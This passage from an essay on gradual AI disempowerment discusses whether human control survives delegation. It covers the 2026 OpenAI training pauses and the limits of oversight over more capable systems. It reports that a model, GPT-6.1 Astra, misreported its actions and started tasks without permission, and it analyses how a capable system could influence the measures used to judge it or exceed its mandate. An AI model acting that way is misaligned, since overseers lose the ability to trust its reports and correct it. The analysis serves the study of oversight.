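The opposing case is that people can delegate work without giving up control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. They count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain influence.

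The law currently gives people an advantage over AI systems. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be human. An AI system cannot own shares or hold public office there either. Andon Labs could replace Luna at any time, even though Luna runs a shop.

Formal control can outlast real control, though. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, many companies keep a human board of directors while AI systems do effectively all the management. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means observed a similar loss of control among the shareholders of large American corporations, who had become so numerous and scattered that managers largely ran the companies without them. Ownership was still worth a good deal, because shareholders received dividends and a hostile buyer could sometimes remove the managers. That value depended on courts that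 enforced shareholders' rights and on buyers who could tell when a company was doing badly.

Property may not protect its owners from a change in the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But that loss was slow. The House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, could veto most laws until 1911, and many families stayed rich from the coal under their land or from rents in growing cities. The landowners also lost power to other people, who owned property too and so had an interest in keeping property rights secure.

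### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI showed that a company could still stop its own systems. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported in August that the company had halted training of its most advanced models for two weeks after finding safety risks in Astra, its next model. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report from Стандарт, connects the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and says it applied to reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to strengthen security and monitoring. It released GPT-6 Astra in September with some cybersecurity abilities restricted, and said it was prepared to slow down again.

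At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that honesty was among the tests it failed. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor did, started tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools where this might be unsafe. OpenAI had by then paused training of its most promising models, but InfoCity says that GPT-6.1 Astra was exempt and that the company planned to base further training and new models on it.

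These decisions are good evidence for the opposing case. OpenAI gave up a product that was better at writing and at long tasks because staff found that it overstepped its limits. If the model had already secretly controlled the company's decisions, it would presumably have secured its own release.

But OpenAI was stopping things that few people outside the company had begun to use. It had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o, which millions of people were using. When OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users' complaints had kept GPT-4o available for longer without any planning by the model. A hospital or tax office that relied on a model for its daily work would have more practical reasons to resist losing it.

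The pauses were also short and voluntary. *Why do we need social singularity?* says the gradual scenarios take progress for granted, and the pauses show that developers can interrupt it. They don't show that anyone could force developers to pause for long while their rivals continued.

### Overseers who understand less

The people who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra could tell that something was wrong with it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that oversight of any authority depends on this ability. He calls the condition "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in how rulers and ruled can think.

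Central banks show how oversight works when experts know more than the people supervising them, but not vastly more. The bank publishes its reasoning, its head answers questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint a different head. These three checks are fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still face hard questions. If each check misses one bad decision in five, and their failures are independent, less than 1 percent of bad decisions get past all three.

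Rost argues that the checks would fail together if the supervised system were far more capable than its supervisors. Reading its reasons, judging its answers and knowing when to replace it all require the ability to assess its performance. Without that ability, three checks might miss as many bad decisions as one. People would still have a legal right to overrule the system, but they would not know when to do so.

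He also explains how such a system's powers might grow even if it was trying to carry out its mandate. Legislators might give it new areas of responsibility because it did well in the first one. In an emergency it might exceed its authority, and people might approve afterwards because it worked. Since most problems overlap, the boundaries of its mandate would be hard to define.

One objection is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Legislators can see whether inflation is near its target without understanding the bank's models. Rost accepts that judging a system by its record is the most promising approach. But he thinks a much more capable system could foresee and influence the measures people use to judge it, and that its actions might change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without them.

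Rost considers whether his result is circular, since theories of democracy assume that citizens can understand their rulers and he defines the system as one they cannot understand. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on his tests. This shows that the tests can be passed, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because no system that fits his definition could pass the test of public understanding. His analysis covers only a single system. He suggests that several systems with different goals might check each other, though how much that would help depends on how different they are.

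### How to tell the cases apart

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend unsupervised, and how complex laws become. The first two figures would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take it back, which is the point Sienicki and Sienicki insist on.

It is more useful to observe who can reverse a decision after delegating it, and how long this takes. In 2016 the Australian government began using a program to demand repayments from people on welfare. The program spread their yearly income evenly over every fortnight, which created false debts for people with irregular work. Recipients and lawyers spotted the mistake quickly, but the government did not concede in court that the method was unlawful until 2019. In 2020 it announced refunds of about 470,000 debts. People reversed the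 decision, but it took years even though anyone could check the arithmetic. It would support Rost if reversals became slower as systems grew more complicated, and the opposing case if institutions got faster at them, perhaps by using other AI systems to find mistakes.

Counting how often people overrule an AI system doesn't show whether they are checking its decisions, because a low number could mean that the decisions are good or that nobody is reading them. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into the pictures they see. A ministry could similarly plant known errors among its AI system's decisions and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also switch the system off for a week to find out whether its staff still know how to do the work.

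The key measure of coup risk is how many people must agree before a government can use force against its own citizens. An army could replace most of its soldiers with machines and still require several officers from separate commands to approve an order. But if one person can give the order alone, replacing the soldiers removes the protection that South Korea had in 2024.
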